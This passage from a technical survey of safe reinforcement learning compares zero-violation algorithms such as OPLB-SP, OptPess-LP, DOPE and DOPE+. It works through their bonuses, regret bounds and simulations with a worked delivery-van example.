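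The remedy is a larger reward bonus. For the mixture to be worth at least 0.8, the shortcut's optimistic reward must be at least 1.05, so the bonus has to rise from 0.2 to 0.25. Any larger bonus makes the mixture look better than both the back road and the best policy. The van then takes the shortcut two days in three, and the margin shrinks. After sixteen times as many trips, the margin is 0.05, the pessimistic cost is 0.5, and the van can take the shortcut every day. The larger bonus thus replaces the exploration phase in Safe-LUCB, but it leads the agent to explore only actions that might have high reward.

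The general proof works the same way. Let w be the margin of the best policy π*, and suppose for now that the agent knows the safe policy's cost, τ − ξ.

- The true cost of π* is at most τ. The estimate may be too high by w, and pessimism adds another w, so the pessimistic cost is at most τ + 2w.
- A policy that plays π* with probability α and the safe policy otherwise has a pessimistic cost of at most τ − (1 − α)ξ + 2αw. This equals τ when (1 − α)ξ = 2αw, which means α = ξ/(ξ + 2w).
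- At that α, the mixture earns less than π* by 1 − α times the difference between their rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall is at most 1 − α, which equals (2/ξ) × αw.
- The mixture's own margin is αw. An extra bonus of 2/ξ times the margin therefore covers the shortfall.

The bonus needs one more margin to cover errors in the reward estimate, as in any optimistic algorithm, so the total bonus is (1 + 2/ξ) times the margin. The mixture's optimistic reward is then at least R(π*). The mixture is a candidate in the second step of OPLB-SP, and the agent picks the candidate with the highest optimistic reward, so the policy it plays also has an optimistic reward of at least R(π*). The argument still holds when the safe policy has its own margin, because that margin contributes to the mixture's margin. The agent doesn't need to compute the mixture, which would require knowing π*.

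From here the regret proof is the one for OptCMDP, with each day's loss at most twice the enlarged bonus.

For the van, 1 + 2/ξ is about 7.7, which makes the bonus 1.53. A factor of 1.25 was enough in the example because the example assumed that the estimates were right, while the formula has to cover the worst case. Suppose instead that the shortcut's true cost is 0.5 and its true reward 0.8, but the estimates are 0.7 and 0.6, each wrong by a full margin. Pessimism then allows a weight of only 3/7 on the shortcut, and the bonus must be 0.87. If the main road also earned nothing and the shortcut earned 1, with an estimate of 0.8, the bonus would have to be the full 1.53. The software cannot distinguish these cases. Since rewards never exceed 1, a bonus of 1.53 is so large that early in training the agent spreads its trips over uncertain routes almost regardless of their estimated rewards.

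### What a small gap costs

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy OPLB-SP plays is safe and the algorithm's regret is at most of order d²/ξ² + d√K/ξ, up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the reward lost while the agent has to play the safe policy, and the second is the sum of the enlarged bonuses. Kitamura and colleagues print the second term as √(d³K)/ξ, but substituting their constants into their general formula gives d√K/ξ, which matches the bound Pacchiano and colleagues proved for OPLB. For an ordinary bandit, Pacchiano and colleagues improve this to √(AK)/ξ.

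These figures are again worst-case. With two routes, a gap of 0.3 and δ = 0.01, the bandit bound of Pacchiano and colleagues, using the printed constants, takes roughly 200,000 rounds to fall below the trivial limit of 1 per round.

They also ran a small simulation to isolate the effect of the gap between the safe action's cost and the budget. It has four actions with rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, and the first action is the known safe one. They lowered the budget in stages to 0.2. The best policy is the same at every stage, because the fourth action has the highest reward and its cost is always within budget. Regret, averaged over ten runs, nevertheless rose as the budget fell, while the costs stayed within budget. With a smaller gap, the agent needed longer to confirm that the fourth action was safe.

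Pacchiano and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this entirely by proving a lower bound on regret of order max(√(AK), 1/ξ²). The first term is the usual regret from learning which of the A actions has the highest reward.

The second term comes from two problems that are hard to tell apart. In both, the main road costs τ − ξ, and an express route gives the most reward but costs τ + 2ξ, so a safe agent can take it at most one day in three. A third route gives half as much reward as the express route. In the first problem it also costs τ + 2ξ, so each trip on it uses budget that would earn more reward on the express route. In the second it costs only τ − ξ, and the agent should take it instead of the main road. Detecting this difference of 3ξ takes on the order of 1/ξ² trips on the third route. Each of those trips loses a fixed amount of reward in the first problem, but an agent that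 skips them loses reward on every day of training in the second. The proof uses rewards above 1, outside the range that the paper assumes elsewhere, so the order of the bound is more reliable than its constants.

For two routes and 10,000 days, √(AK) is about 141, and 1/ξ² is about 11 when the gap is 0.3. The second term is larger than the first when the gap is below about 0.08, and at a gap of 0.05 it is 400.

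The upper bound has a factor of 1/ξ on the √K term, and this lower bound does not. Kitamura and colleagues note that every existing algorithm with zero violation has the factor and that whether it can be removed is an open question. A variation on the van's problem suggests that the factor is unavoidable if the agent must be safe in every round. Suppose the shortcut's reward is 0.8 and its cost is either 0.5, exactly on budget, or 0.505. Even after 10,000 trips, chance alone moves the average observed cost by about 0.005, so the agent cannot reliably tell the two costs apart. If the cost is 0.505, a safe agent may take the shortcut on at most 98.4 per cent of days and must use the main road on the rest. An agent that has to be safe with probability 0.99 must therefore limit its use of the shortcut even when the cost is 0.5, and it loses about 82 in reward over the 10,000 days.

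Raising the main road's cost from 0.2 to 0.47 cuts the gap from 0.3 to 0.03. Each trip on the main road then saves much less of the budget, so the agent needs many more of them to offset the same possible excess. Its share of shortcut days falls to 86 per cent, and the loss rises to about 714. The loss is roughly proportional to 1/ξ. The undetectable difference in cost shrinks like 1/√K, so the total loss over K days grows like √K/ξ.

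*Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a related setting where the agent must earn minimum amounts of revenue. An agent that is wrongly pessimistic loses reward, and one that is wrongly optimistic breaks the constraint, so the sum of regret and violation must grow at least as fast as √K in the worst case.

An agent can avoid part of this burden by accepting some violations early on. Liu, Shi and Li (2021) take this approach in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*. Their algorithm adjusts a penalty on cost instead of searching a safe set, so it takes about as much computation as an ordinary linear bandit algorithm. They prove zero violation only after an initial period whose length does not depend on K. Their regret bound still depends on the gap, through a factor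 of 1/ξ on part of the √K term.

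## OptPess-LP: zero violation from a known safe policy

Outside the bandit setting, the agent also has to learn where each action leads. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost in problems with many states, but assumes that the agent already knows every transition probability. This assumption is meant for cases such as a Mars rover, whose engineers can model how it moves but do not know which places are hazardous.

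C-UCRL runs continuously instead of in separate days, and its budget limits the long-run average cost per step. The designer supplies a safe baseline policy. In round k, the agent follows the baseline for a fixed number of steps, h, and then updates its confidence intervals. It solves a linear program using the upper end of every reward and cost interval, and follows the resulting policy for (k − 1)h steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent plays stays within the budget.

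Regret grows like T^(3/4), where T is the total number of steps. Over a million steps that is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for √T, ignoring constants. The rate is slow because the proof uses only the data that the baseline collects. After k rounds, the baseline has run for about kh steps, so the margins are of order 1/√k. The agent then spends about kh steps on a policy with errors of that size, which adds about √k to the regret. Over n rounds the regret adds up to about n^(3/2), and T grows like n², which gives T^(3/4).

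The proof also needs a baseline that tries every action in every state, so the van's main-road policy does not qualify. A policy that takes the shortcut on one leg in ten would qualify, and its expected cost is only 1.6 a day, but someone would have to know in advance that it is safe.

OptPess-LP, which Liu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2021, removes both restrictions. The agent starts without knowing the transitions, and its safe policy may earn little reward. OptPess-LP was the first algorithm to combine √K regret with zero violation in this setting.

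### What the agent must know on the first day

Liu and colleagues assume that some policy π⁰ has an expected cost c⁰ strictly below the budget τ, and that the agent knows both π⁰ and c⁰. For the van, π⁰ takes the main road throughout, c⁰ = 1 and τ = 3, so the safety gap ξ is 2. Under this assumption, they guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is safe in every episode.

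The existence of a safe policy would not be enough. Suppose the van makes one trip a day with a budget of 0.5, and nobody has driven either of its two routes. One route has a hard-braking probability of 0.2 and the other 0.9, but nobody knows which is which. A strictly safe policy exists in either case, with a gap of 0.3.

On the first day, the software can only choose a probability p of taking A. Its expected cost is 0.2p + 0.9(1 − p) in one case and 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) in the other. These always add up to 1.1, so at least one is 0.55 or more. Every first-day policy is therefore over budget in at least one case. Even if the software picks p at random, it will pick an unsafe policy at least half the time in one of the cases. So no algorithm can guarantee safety from the first episode here with probability above one half, let alone 0.99.

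If the software knows that A costs 0.2, it can take A safely and also start to learn about B. Even if the van brakes hard on every trip along B, taking B with probability 0.375 has an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.625 + 0.375 = 0.5, which is exactly the budget. The gap between A's cost and the budget makes this exploration possible. If A cost 0.47, the software could take B on fewer than 6 per cent of days, and if A cost exactly 0.5, it could never try B without some risk of going over budget. The known policy therefore has to be strictly safe.

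A known safe policy is still a standard assumption for zero violation throughout learning, according to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), whose *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* studies agents that balance several rewards at once. They suggest that a cautious rule-based controller could serve as this policy in autonomous driving. Their extended algorithms still achieve zero violation when the agent knows the policy but not its costs, and allow a constant total violation when it knows neither. Guarantees also depend on such knowledge when the limit applies to each step. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) cites earlier work that met such limits with high probability by using known safe actions, and work without a known safe policy that only bounded the total violation.

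### How the algorithm chooses each day's policy

The software takes K, δ, π⁰, c⁰ and τ as inputs. It counts its visits N to each combination of leg, district and action, of which the van has 100. Each morning it does the following:

1. It computes the average reward and average cost for each combination, and the share of visits that led to each next district. These shares are its estimated transition probabilities.
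2. It computes one margin, √(Z/N), for all of these estimates, where Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ).
3. It adds (1 + HS) margins to each average cost. To each average reward it adds a larger multiple, which the next part of the section derives.
4. It calculates the main road's pessimistic cost for the whole day, using the raised costs and the estimated transitions. If this is at or above the midpoint between c⁰ and τ, which for the van is 2, it drives the main road.
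5. Otherwise, it solves a linear program for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most τ.

The linear program has 100 unknowns and is almost the same as the one in OptCMDP-bonus. The main change is that OptPess-LP adds a bonus to the cost instead of subtracting one.

The test in step 4 deals with a problem that Zheng and Ratliff left partly open. Early in training, the margins can be so wide that no policy appears to fit the budget, and the linear program then has no solution. Zheng and Ratliff suggest running the baseline until a solution appears, but leave a proof to future work. In OptPess-LP, the van drives the main road even though that road fails the software's test. After the first day, with one visit to each leg, the main road's pessimistic cost is roughly 2,700 against a budget of 3, when K is a million and δ is 0.01, so the only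 grounds for treating the road as safe is the assumption that it is.

A threshold of 3 would give the program a solution, but the main road would then use up the whole pessimistic budget and leave no room for exploration. The midpoint leaves at least one unit. An untried shortcut on the last leg has a cost bonus of about 270, so with one unit of room the program can take it with a probability of about 1 in 270. After 100 trips the bonus is about 27, and the probability can rise to about 1 in 27. The van moves away from the main road in small steps, because trips on the shortcut lower its bonus and allow the program to take it more often.

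The algorithm never checks whether the assumption is true. If the main road's real cost were 3.5 instead of 1, the van would exceed its budget every day. With high probability, a policy's pessimistic cost is at least its true cost, so the main road's pessimistic cost would never fall below the threshold of 2 and the van would never leave that road. If the real cost were 2.5, the van would be safe but would still never leave the main road, and its regret would grow in proportion to K.

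The proof requires only an upper bound on c⁰ that lies below the budget τ. If the agent does not know c⁰, Liu and colleagues show in an appendix that it can play π⁰ until the average cost is clearly below τ, then run OptPess-LP with a cautious estimate of c⁰. With high probability, this estimate is at most the midpoint between c⁰ and τ, so the algorithm keeps at least half of the original gap and the regret bound has the same order.

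The paper's formula for the length of this phase gives about nine days for the van, with K of a million and a failure probability of 0.01. The formula seems to contain a mistake, because it divides the variance of the average by H, as if each leg were a separate measurement of the day's total cost. A standard bound for a daily total between 0 and 10 gives about 3,800 days. The conclusion still holds, since the number of days grows only with the logarithm of K and the van follows a safe policy throughout.

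### Why the cost bonus has a factor of 51

In a bandit, the cost bonus only has to cover errors in the estimate of an action's own cost. With many steps, it must also cover errors in the estimate of where the action leads, because those errors change the predicted cost of the remaining steps. The bonus in OptCMDP-bonus does the same.

Liu and colleagues use the simplest bound on this error. They allow one margin of error for each of the S = 5 next districts and multiply it by the largest possible later cost, H = 10, which gives 50 margins. The error in the action's own cost adds one more, for a total of 1 + HS = 51.

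The rest of the safety proof uses the value difference lemma, a standard identity that expresses the gap between a policy's pessimistic cost and its true cost as a sum over legs. Each leg contributes its bonus, plus or minus the errors in its estimated cost and transitions. Since the bonus is at least as large as the errors, no leg's contribution is negative, and the pessimistic cost is at least the true cost. This holds for all policies at once, including those the van has never driven, so every policy the linear program accepts is safe.

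A factor of 51 is larger than necessary for the van. Transition errors on the last leg are harmless because nothing follows it, yet the bonus there is the same as on the first leg. On the eighth leg, the cost over the rest of the day is at most 2, not 10. The five probabilities also must add up to 1, so the software cannot underestimate all of them at once.

The number of visits needed to reach a given bonus grows with the square of this factor. With K of a million and δ of 0.01, Z is about 27.4. If the software knew the transitions, as in C-UCRL, the cost bonus would be a single margin, which falls below 1 after 28 visits. With 51 margins, it takes 51² = 2,601 times as many visits, or roughly 71,000. Each leg has its own count, which grows by at most one visit a day, so reaching 71,000 takes about 195 years. Until then, the bonus alone is larger than any cost the van can incur on one leg.

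### Why the reward bonus is 21 times larger

The reward multiplier is 1 + HS + 4H(1 + HS)/ξ, which is 51 + 1,020 = 1,071 for the van. The 51 covers errors in the estimated rewards and transitions, as it does for cost. The other 1,020 compensates for pessimism about cost, which may rule out the best policy π*.

The argument is the one from the bandit case, where a mixture of π* and the safe policy fits the pessimistic budget and the reward bonus has to be large enough to make that mixture look at least as good as π* really is. Three changes make the bonus grow:

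- The pessimistic cost of π* may be too high by up to 2 × 51 margins per leg, where the bandit proof had two margins in all.
- The main road's pessimistic cost is only known to be below the midpoint, so the room it leaves is at least ξ/2 instead of ξ. This doubles the share of days that the mixture must give up to the main road.
- Giving up π* for a day can lose as much as H = 10 in reward, where a single-step bandit could lose only 1.

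Multiplying these together gives 2 × 51 × 2 × 10 / 2 = 1,020.

Unlike in the bandit, the mixture is not itself one of the policies that the linear program considers. The mixture uses a coin toss each morning to choose either π* or the main road for the whole day, while the program's policies randomise separately in each district on each leg. The two are equivalent in expectation, because for every such mixture the program includes a policy with the same visit frequencies. Suppose the van reaches the harbour district on leg 4 with probability 0.6 under π*, which takes the shortcut there, and with probability 0.2 under the main-road policy. An even mixture is there on 40 per cent of days and takes the shortcut on 30 per cent, so the equivalent policy takes the shortcut on three quarters of its visits.

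The table gives the bonuses for K of a million and δ of 0.01, although real rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1.

| Visits to one leg, district and action | One margin | Cost bonus (× 51) | Reward bonus (× 1,071) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 | 26.7 | 561 |
| 10,000 | 0.052 | 2.7 | 56 |
| 71,000 | 0.020 | 1.0 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0052 | 0.27 | 5.6 |

The last row describes an action the van takes on the same leg, in the same district, every day of training. Its reward bonus is still more than five times the largest possible reward. The bonus would fall below 1 only after about 31 million visits, and the run has only a million days.

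Bonuses this large outweigh what the agent has learned about rewards. Two actions with 10,000 and 40,000 visits have bonuses of about 56 and 28, and their average rewards can't differ by enough to make up for that gap. Among the policies that satisfy the pessimistic budget, the agent mostly takes the actions it has tried least. This is safe because the cost limit applies regardless of the reward bonus, but it is a very inefficient way to look for a good route.

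As in the bandit case, a smaller gap is worse because it increases the reward multiplier. If the van's known policy had a cost of 2.9 instead of 1, the gap would be 0.1 and the multiplier would be 20,451.

### The theorem and its proof

Liu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, OptPess-LP has zero violation and a regret of order

(H³/ξ)·√(S³AK) + H⁵S³A / min(ξ², ξ),

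up to logarithmic factors. They divide the regret into three parts.

**Days on the safe policy.** Each day on which the main road fails the test loses at most H = 10 in reward, so limiting the number of these days limits the total loss. On each of them, the main road's pessimistic cost is at least the midpoint while its true cost is c⁰, so the forecast is wrong by at least ξ/2. Over n such days, the errors add up to at least nξ/2. But driving the main road also improves the forecast, so they add up to at most about H²√(S³An), plus a term of order H⁴S³A. Since nξ/2 grows faster than √n, both bounds can hold only while n is small. If n is at most 100√n, for example, then n is at most 10,000.

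In general, n is at most of order H⁴S³A / min(ξ², ξ), and this bound depends on K only through logarithms. Multiplying the bound by the loss of H per day gives the second term of the theorem. The bound can be very large. With the van's bonuses, the safe-policy phase would last longer than the million days of training.

On the remaining days, the large reward bonus ensures that the optimistic forecast for the policy the agent plays is at least R(π*), so the part of the regret equal to R(π*) minus this forecast is never positive.

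The forecast for each day's policy exceeds its actual reward by roughly 1,071 margins per leg, so the proof adds up the margins along the routes the van actually drives. As in the proof for OptCMDP, margins that shrink like 1/√n have a total that grows like √n. The sum over all combinations of leg, district and action is about H√(SAK). Multiplying this by the reward multiplier, which is of order H²S/ξ, gives the theorem's leading term.

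Only forecasts for policies the van drives matter here, so the estimated transitions do not have to become accurate everywhere. If the van never reaches the harbour on leg 6, the estimates for the harbour's roads on that leg may stay wrong for ever.

For the van, the leading term is about 7,900√K and the fixed term is 12.5 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. A day can lose at most 10 in reward, so the bound is informative only once it falls below 10K, after about 2.5 million days. The bound for OptCMDP was 707√K, and its violations also grow like √K. Removing the violations multiplies the leading term by H√S/ξ, or about 11. Liu and colleagues give the factor as H/ξ, which is 5 for the van, because their comparison uses the larger S³ version of the OptCMDP bound.

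These are worst-case figures, but the bonuses are part of the algorithm as well as the proof. OptPess-LP adds 51 and 1,071 margins when it plans, so a loose analysis makes it more cautious. It did poorly when later researchers simulated it.

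## DOPE and DOPE+: less time spent on the safe policy

Liu and colleagues proved their theorem about OptPess-LP without simulating the algorithm. Bura and colleagues implemented it for a NeurIPS 2022 paper and found its performance "singularly bad". The agent stayed within budget, but it chose its safe policy for such long stretches that it learned very little and its regret kept growing in proportion to the number of episodes.

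They say this happened because pessimism about cost held the agent back more than the reward bonus drew it forward. Their algorithm, DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), adds optimism about where actions lead. It keeps zero violation and √K regret, and it still needs to know a strictly safe policy and its expected cost at the start.

### Optimism about the transitions

DOPE plays the safe policy for the first K₀ episodes, where K₀ is fixed in advance. After that, it solves a linear program before each episode, as OptPess-LP does. OptPess-LP plans with the observed transition frequencies, while DOPE can plan with any transition probabilities within the margins around those frequencies. DOPE chooses the policy and the probabilities together to maximize the predicted reward. This is the larger program from OptCMDP, with 500 unknowns for the van instead of 100.

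The program uses pessimistic costs. Here b is the margin on an action's average cost, and m is the sum of the margins on its transition probabilities, one for each possible next district. DOPE adds b + H·m to the average cost and (3H/ξ)·b + (H²/ξ)·m to the average reward. For the van, it adds b + 10m to the cost and 15b + 50m to the reward.

DOPE also sets its margins differently from OptPess-LP, which uses the same margin for every next district, however likely the van is to go there. DOPE's margin for a next district with observed frequency p is √(4p(1 − p)L/n) + 14L/(3n), where n is the number of visits and L is a logarithm. For the van, L is about 23.7 when K is a million and δ is 0.01. The first term is zero when p is 0 or 1, so DOPE learns quickly about actions whose result is predictable. The table gives the total cost bonus per leg.

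| Visits | OptPess-LP | DOPE, five next districts equally likely | DOPE, next district always the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| 71,000 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.013 |

In theory, the new margins save a factor of √S, because if S probabilities add up to 1, their square roots add up to at most √S. With only five districts, DOPE's larger constants cancel most of that saving unless the van's movements are predictable.

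### Why the chosen model cannot hide a violation

Like DOPE, OptCMDP chooses its own transition model, and it exceeds the cost budget because it can choose one that underestimates a policy's cost. DOPE's safety therefore depends on a cost bonus large enough to cover the largest possible underestimate.

1. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, every true cost and transition probability lies within its margin in every episode. The remaining steps assume this.
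2. In the first K₀ episodes, the agent plays the safe policy, which is within budget by assumption.
3. In a later episode, the program returns a policy and a model. In that model, the policy's average costs plus all the bonuses add up to at most τ.
4. The average cost plus b is at least the true cost of each action. So in the chosen model, the policy's true costs add up to at most τ minus the transition bonuses, the H·m terms, collected along the way.
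5. Moving from the chosen model to the real world can raise the policy's expected cost by at most the same sum of transition bonuses. The real expected cost is therefore at most τ.

A violation could go unnoticed in the fifth step. The value difference lemma, which OptPess-LP's proof also uses, splits the difference in expected cost between the two worlds into one error per leg. The real and chosen probabilities both lie within a margin of the observed frequencies, so they can differ by up to two margins for any next district. But probabilities add up to 1, so any probability one district gains must come from others. The total probability that moves between districts is therefore at most half the sum of these maximum differences, which is m. Each unit of moved probability changes the cost of the rest of the day by at most H, so each leg's error is at most H·m.

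Yu and colleagues later restated DOPE's transition bonus as 2H·m, which is what the argument gives without the halving. But the smaller bonus that Bura and colleagues published is enough.

For the shortcut that may lead to the school district, an optimistic model can understate the cost of the next leg by at most 0.16. The shortcut's two transition margins of 0.1 add up to 0.2, so the bonus for taking it is 10 × 0.2 = 2, far more than needed. Most of the excess comes from multiplying by ten legs when only one is affected.

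The argument holds on any day when the program has a solution, whether or not K₀ episodes have passed. An agent could therefore try to solve the program every morning and drive the main road only when there is no solution. K₀ matters for the regret bound, which requires the program to have a solution on every day after the first K₀ episodes.

### A smaller bonus for reward

Optimism about transitions also lets DOPE use less optimism about reward. In OptPess-LP the reward bonus was 21 times the cost bonus. In DOPE the transition part of the reward bonus is only H/ξ times the cost bonus, which is five times for the van.

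As before, the proof mixes the best safe policy π* with just enough of the known safe policy to fit the pessimistic budget. Mixing lowers the reward by at most H/ξ times the largest amount by which the pessimistic estimate can exceed the mixture's true cost, so a bonus of that size makes up for the loss.

Suppose the software has measured the main road exactly but could overstate the cost of π* by 2. If a mixture plays π* on half the days, pessimism can overstate its cost by 1. Taking the main road on the other half leaves ½ × 2 = 1 unit of slack, so the mixture just fits. Its bonus is 5. The mixture actually earns (6.67 + 5) / 2, about 5.83, which is only 0.83 less than π*, but the software can only bound the loss at 5 from its data.

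OptPess-LP needed a larger reward bonus because it had to compare policies under estimated transitions, and because only half the gap was guaranteed to stay free under its safe policy. DOPE's program can choose the true transition probabilities, since they lie within the margins, so the proof can compare policies entirely under the true transitions. After a million visits to an action with five equally likely next districts, DOPE's reward bonus is 1.1, compared with 5.6 for OptPess-LP.

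Bura and colleagues prove a regret of order (H³/ξ)·√(S²AK), a factor of √S better than OptPess-LP's. Their theorem leaves out terms that do not grow with K, and the largest of these in the proof is S⁴H⁹A/ξ², about 3 × 10¹¹ for the van. A day can lose at most 10, so for the first 30 billion days the full bound is higher than the most the van could lose. The simulations are therefore better evidence than the bound for preferring DOPE to its predecessor.

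### What the simulations found

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptPess-LP, OptCMDP and AlwaysSafe, averaging 20 runs of each. AlwaysSafe, published by Simão, Jansen and Spaan in 2021, requires a problem whose safety-relevant features can be separated from the rest, which makes a safe policy easy to construct. It then combines OptCMDP's optimistic model with a budget tightened by a heuristic, and it has no regret bound.

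The smallest test has three states in a circle, deterministic movement and episodes of H = 6 steps. At each step the agent moves to the next state or stays put. Staying gives a reward equal to the state's number and has a cost of 1, while moving has no reward or cost. The cost budget is 3. (The paper describes the reward as a cost to minimise, but then always moving would minimise both costs and the budget would not matter.) An agent that starts in state 1 and ignores the budget goes to state 3 and stays there for the remaining four steps, for a reward of 12 at a cost of 4. The best safe policy stays in state 3 for only three steps, for a reward of 9.

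The known safe policy was the best one for a budget of 0.6, a fifth of the real budget, and it earns 1.8. Each episode on it therefore adds 7.2 to the regret, so the length of the safe-policy phase matters a lot. (The paper's appendix gives a tenth of the budget for this problem, which would make the loss 8.1.) Ignoring constants and logarithms, in theory that phase lasts about 4,000 episodes for DOPE and 29,000 for OptPess-LP.

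The other main test models a device that streams video from a wireless base station. The state is the number of packets in the device's buffer, from 0 to 20. At each of the H = 10 steps in an episode, the agent picks a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which delivers a packet with probability 0.1. The agent tries to avoid an empty buffer while using the fast service at most five times per episode on average.

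| Algorithm | Three-state problem | Video streaming |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Low regret, large violation | Lowest regret, significant violation |
| AlwaysSafe (two variants) | No violation, but regret never slowed to √K growth | Does not apply |
| OptPess-LP | No violation, high regret, slow to reach √K growth | No violation, regret still growing linearly at the end |
| DOPE | No violation, √K growth soonest of the safe algorithms | No violation, linear regret at first, then √K growth |

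DOPE's advantage over OptPess-LP was clearer in the streaming problem, which has more states. Bura and colleagues credit the double optimism, but the narrower margins probably helped too. The buffer can only gain a packet, lose one or stay the same, so at most three of the 21 next states are possible. DOPE's margins for the other 18 shrink like 1/n, while OptPess-LP adds a full margin for each of them. Movement in the three-state problem is entirely predictable, which is the best case for DOPE. No run had one change without the other, so their effects can't be separated.

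A third problem, stock control in a small warehouse, gave the same ranking. DOPE's regret grew linearly until the algorithm stopped using the safe policy, then grew as √K. Less cautious safe policies lowered DOPE's regret modestly.

All the algorithms ran with the untuned margins from their original papers. The results for OptPess-LP therefore show how much performance it loses by using the margins its proof requires. A practitioner could shrink the margins and might do much better, but would lose the guarantee. The environments are also tiny, so the tests are better evidence of how these algorithms rank than of how useful they are.

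### A bonus that can grow

Yu and colleagues found a gap in DOPE's proof, which requires the safe policy to keep fitting the pessimistic budget once it first fits. This holds if bonuses never grow, but DOPE's transition bonus can grow when the agent sees something new.

Suppose the van has driven one road 10,000 times and always ended up in the same district. The observed frequency is 1 for that district and 0 for the others, so the main part of every transition margin is zero, and the transition bonus is 0.553. On the next trip, the van ends up at the harbour. One frequency is now slightly below 1 and another slightly above 0, so their margins widen and the bonus rises to 0.573, even though the software has more data.

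This makes no policy unsafe, because the larger bonus still covers the errors. But the pessimistic cost of the main road may rise above the budget again after K₀ days, and the linear program may then have no solution. An agent could return to the main road on those days, but DOPE's regret proof does not include the resulting loss.

Replacing the sum of margins with its upper limit repairs the proof, because the limit depends only on the number of visits and so can never grow. However, DOPE then loses its quick learning about predictable actions. For the road that always led to the same district, the cost bonus after 10,000 visits rises from 0.62 to about 5.4, partly because Yu and colleagues use the factor 2H.

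### DOPE+ and the variance of a day's cost

DOPE+, from the same paper, shrinks the transition bonus in another way. DOPE assumes that on every leg, a wrong guess about the next district can change the cost of the rest of the day by up to H, which can be true of one leg but not of all of them. For example, if the first leg determines whether the van spends the day in a quiet or busy part of town, it may settle most of the day's cost, and the later legs can then change that cost only a little.

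An error in the transition probabilities matters only if the possible next districts differ in what the rest of the day will cost, because the probabilities add up to 1. Leaving out logarithms, the effect on a leg is at most of order √(S/n) times the standard deviation of that remaining cost. DOPE in effect uses H for each standard deviation, which allows the variances to total H³ over the day, or 1,000 for the van.

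The law of total variance gives a much lower limit. The variances on the separate legs are parts of the variance of the day's total cost, which is at most of order H² because the total lies between 0 and H. Yu and colleagues prove a limit of 2H² on the sum of the leg variances, or 200 for the van. Averaged over H legs, the variance is of order H per leg, and the standard deviation is of order √H. This reduces the main factor in the transition bonus from 2H to 8√H, and the regret bound's dependence on H from H³ to H^2.5.

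The new factor is no improvement for the van, because 8√10 is about 25 and 2 × 10 is 20. It is smaller only in episodes of more than 16 steps. The printed bonus also contains extra terms. One of them, 4S√(HA/K), does not shrink with visits and adds about 0.09 to the cost of every leg for a run of a million days. Another, 10⁴H²S² times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits, is still about 13,000 per leg after a million visits. The rate does improve for long episodes and a great deal of data, but the formula is not practical for running the van.

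Yu and colleagues tested DOPE+ against DOPE on a modified version of the three-state problem, with H = 30, 200,000 episodes and 5 runs. Neither algorithm violated the constraint, and DOPE+ had lower regret. With the constants printed in the paper, the bonus would still exceed 100,000 per step at the end of the run, whatever the failure probability. No policy could meet a budget with a bonus that large, so the test presumably used much smaller constants than the theorem requires. The results therefore support the variance idea more than the algorithm in the theorem.

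### How long the agent stays on the safe policy

DOPE+ appeared in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2025. Its safe-policy phase is of order H³S²A/ξ². The table compares the three algorithms using the van's values, S = 5, A = 2, H = 10 and ξ = 2, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Safe-policy phase | For the van | Leading term of regret | For the van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H⁴S³A / min(ξ², ξ) | 1,250,000 days | (H³/ξ)√(S³AK) | 7,900√K |
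| DOPE | H⁴S²A / ξ² | 125,000 days | (H³/ξ)√(S²AK) | 3,500√K |
| DOPE+ | H³S²A / ξ² | 12,500 days | (H^2.5/ξ)√(S²AK) | 1,100√K |

DOPE's phase is a tenth as long as OptPess-LP's. Its weaker dependence on S accounts for a factor of five. The remaining factor of two arises because OptPess-LP's bound divides by ξ, not ξ², when the gap is above 1.

The constants make a considerable difference. With a run of a million days, δ of 0.01 and the printed margins, DOPE's proof guarantees that the program has a solution after about 42,000 days if the van visits the districts in a fixed order. OptPess-LP would need about 7 million days. If every next district is equally likely, DOPE would need about 5.7 million days and OptPess-LP about 36 million, so neither algorithm would leave the main road during the run.

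A separate phase on the safe policy is not strictly necessary. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) analyses S-OPS, an algorithm that Stradi and others introduced in 2025. Each day, S-OPS chooses a promising policy and calculates a pessimistic cost for it, capped at H, the most a day can cost. It then picks at random between the promising policy and the safe one, with just enough probability on the safe one to bring the expected cost down to the budget.

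On the van's first day, the pessimistic cost of any new policy is 10. The main road costs 1, so the van must take it with probability 7/9 to keep the expected cost at the limit of 7/9 × 1 + 2/9 × 10 = 3. The van can therefore try something new on two days in nine before it has any data. DOPE and OptPess-LP do not cap their estimates, so a bonus larger than any possible cost rules out exploration that would have been safe.

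The van learns much faster this way, but it is safe only in expectation. On two days in nine it may take ten shortcuts and brake hard seven times on average. Someone who cares about the worst single day may well prefer the 42,000 days on the main road.

### How much of the remaining regret is unavoidable

Yu and colleagues compare their bound with the lower bound for learning without a budget, which is of order √(H³SAK). For the van, this lower bound is 100√K, and the DOPE+ bound is still about eleven times larger. The ratio is √S × H/ξ. If ξ is a fixed fraction of H, as when a safe policy uses almost none of a generous budget, the ratio grows only with √S.

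However, H/ξ is large when the gap is small, and a lower bound for unconstrained learning cannot show whether the safety constraint makes this unavoidable or better algorithms could avoid it. For several years nobody knew whether the factor 1/ξ on the √K term was necessary. Zuo and Stradi largely settle this, and the answer depends on which gap is meant.

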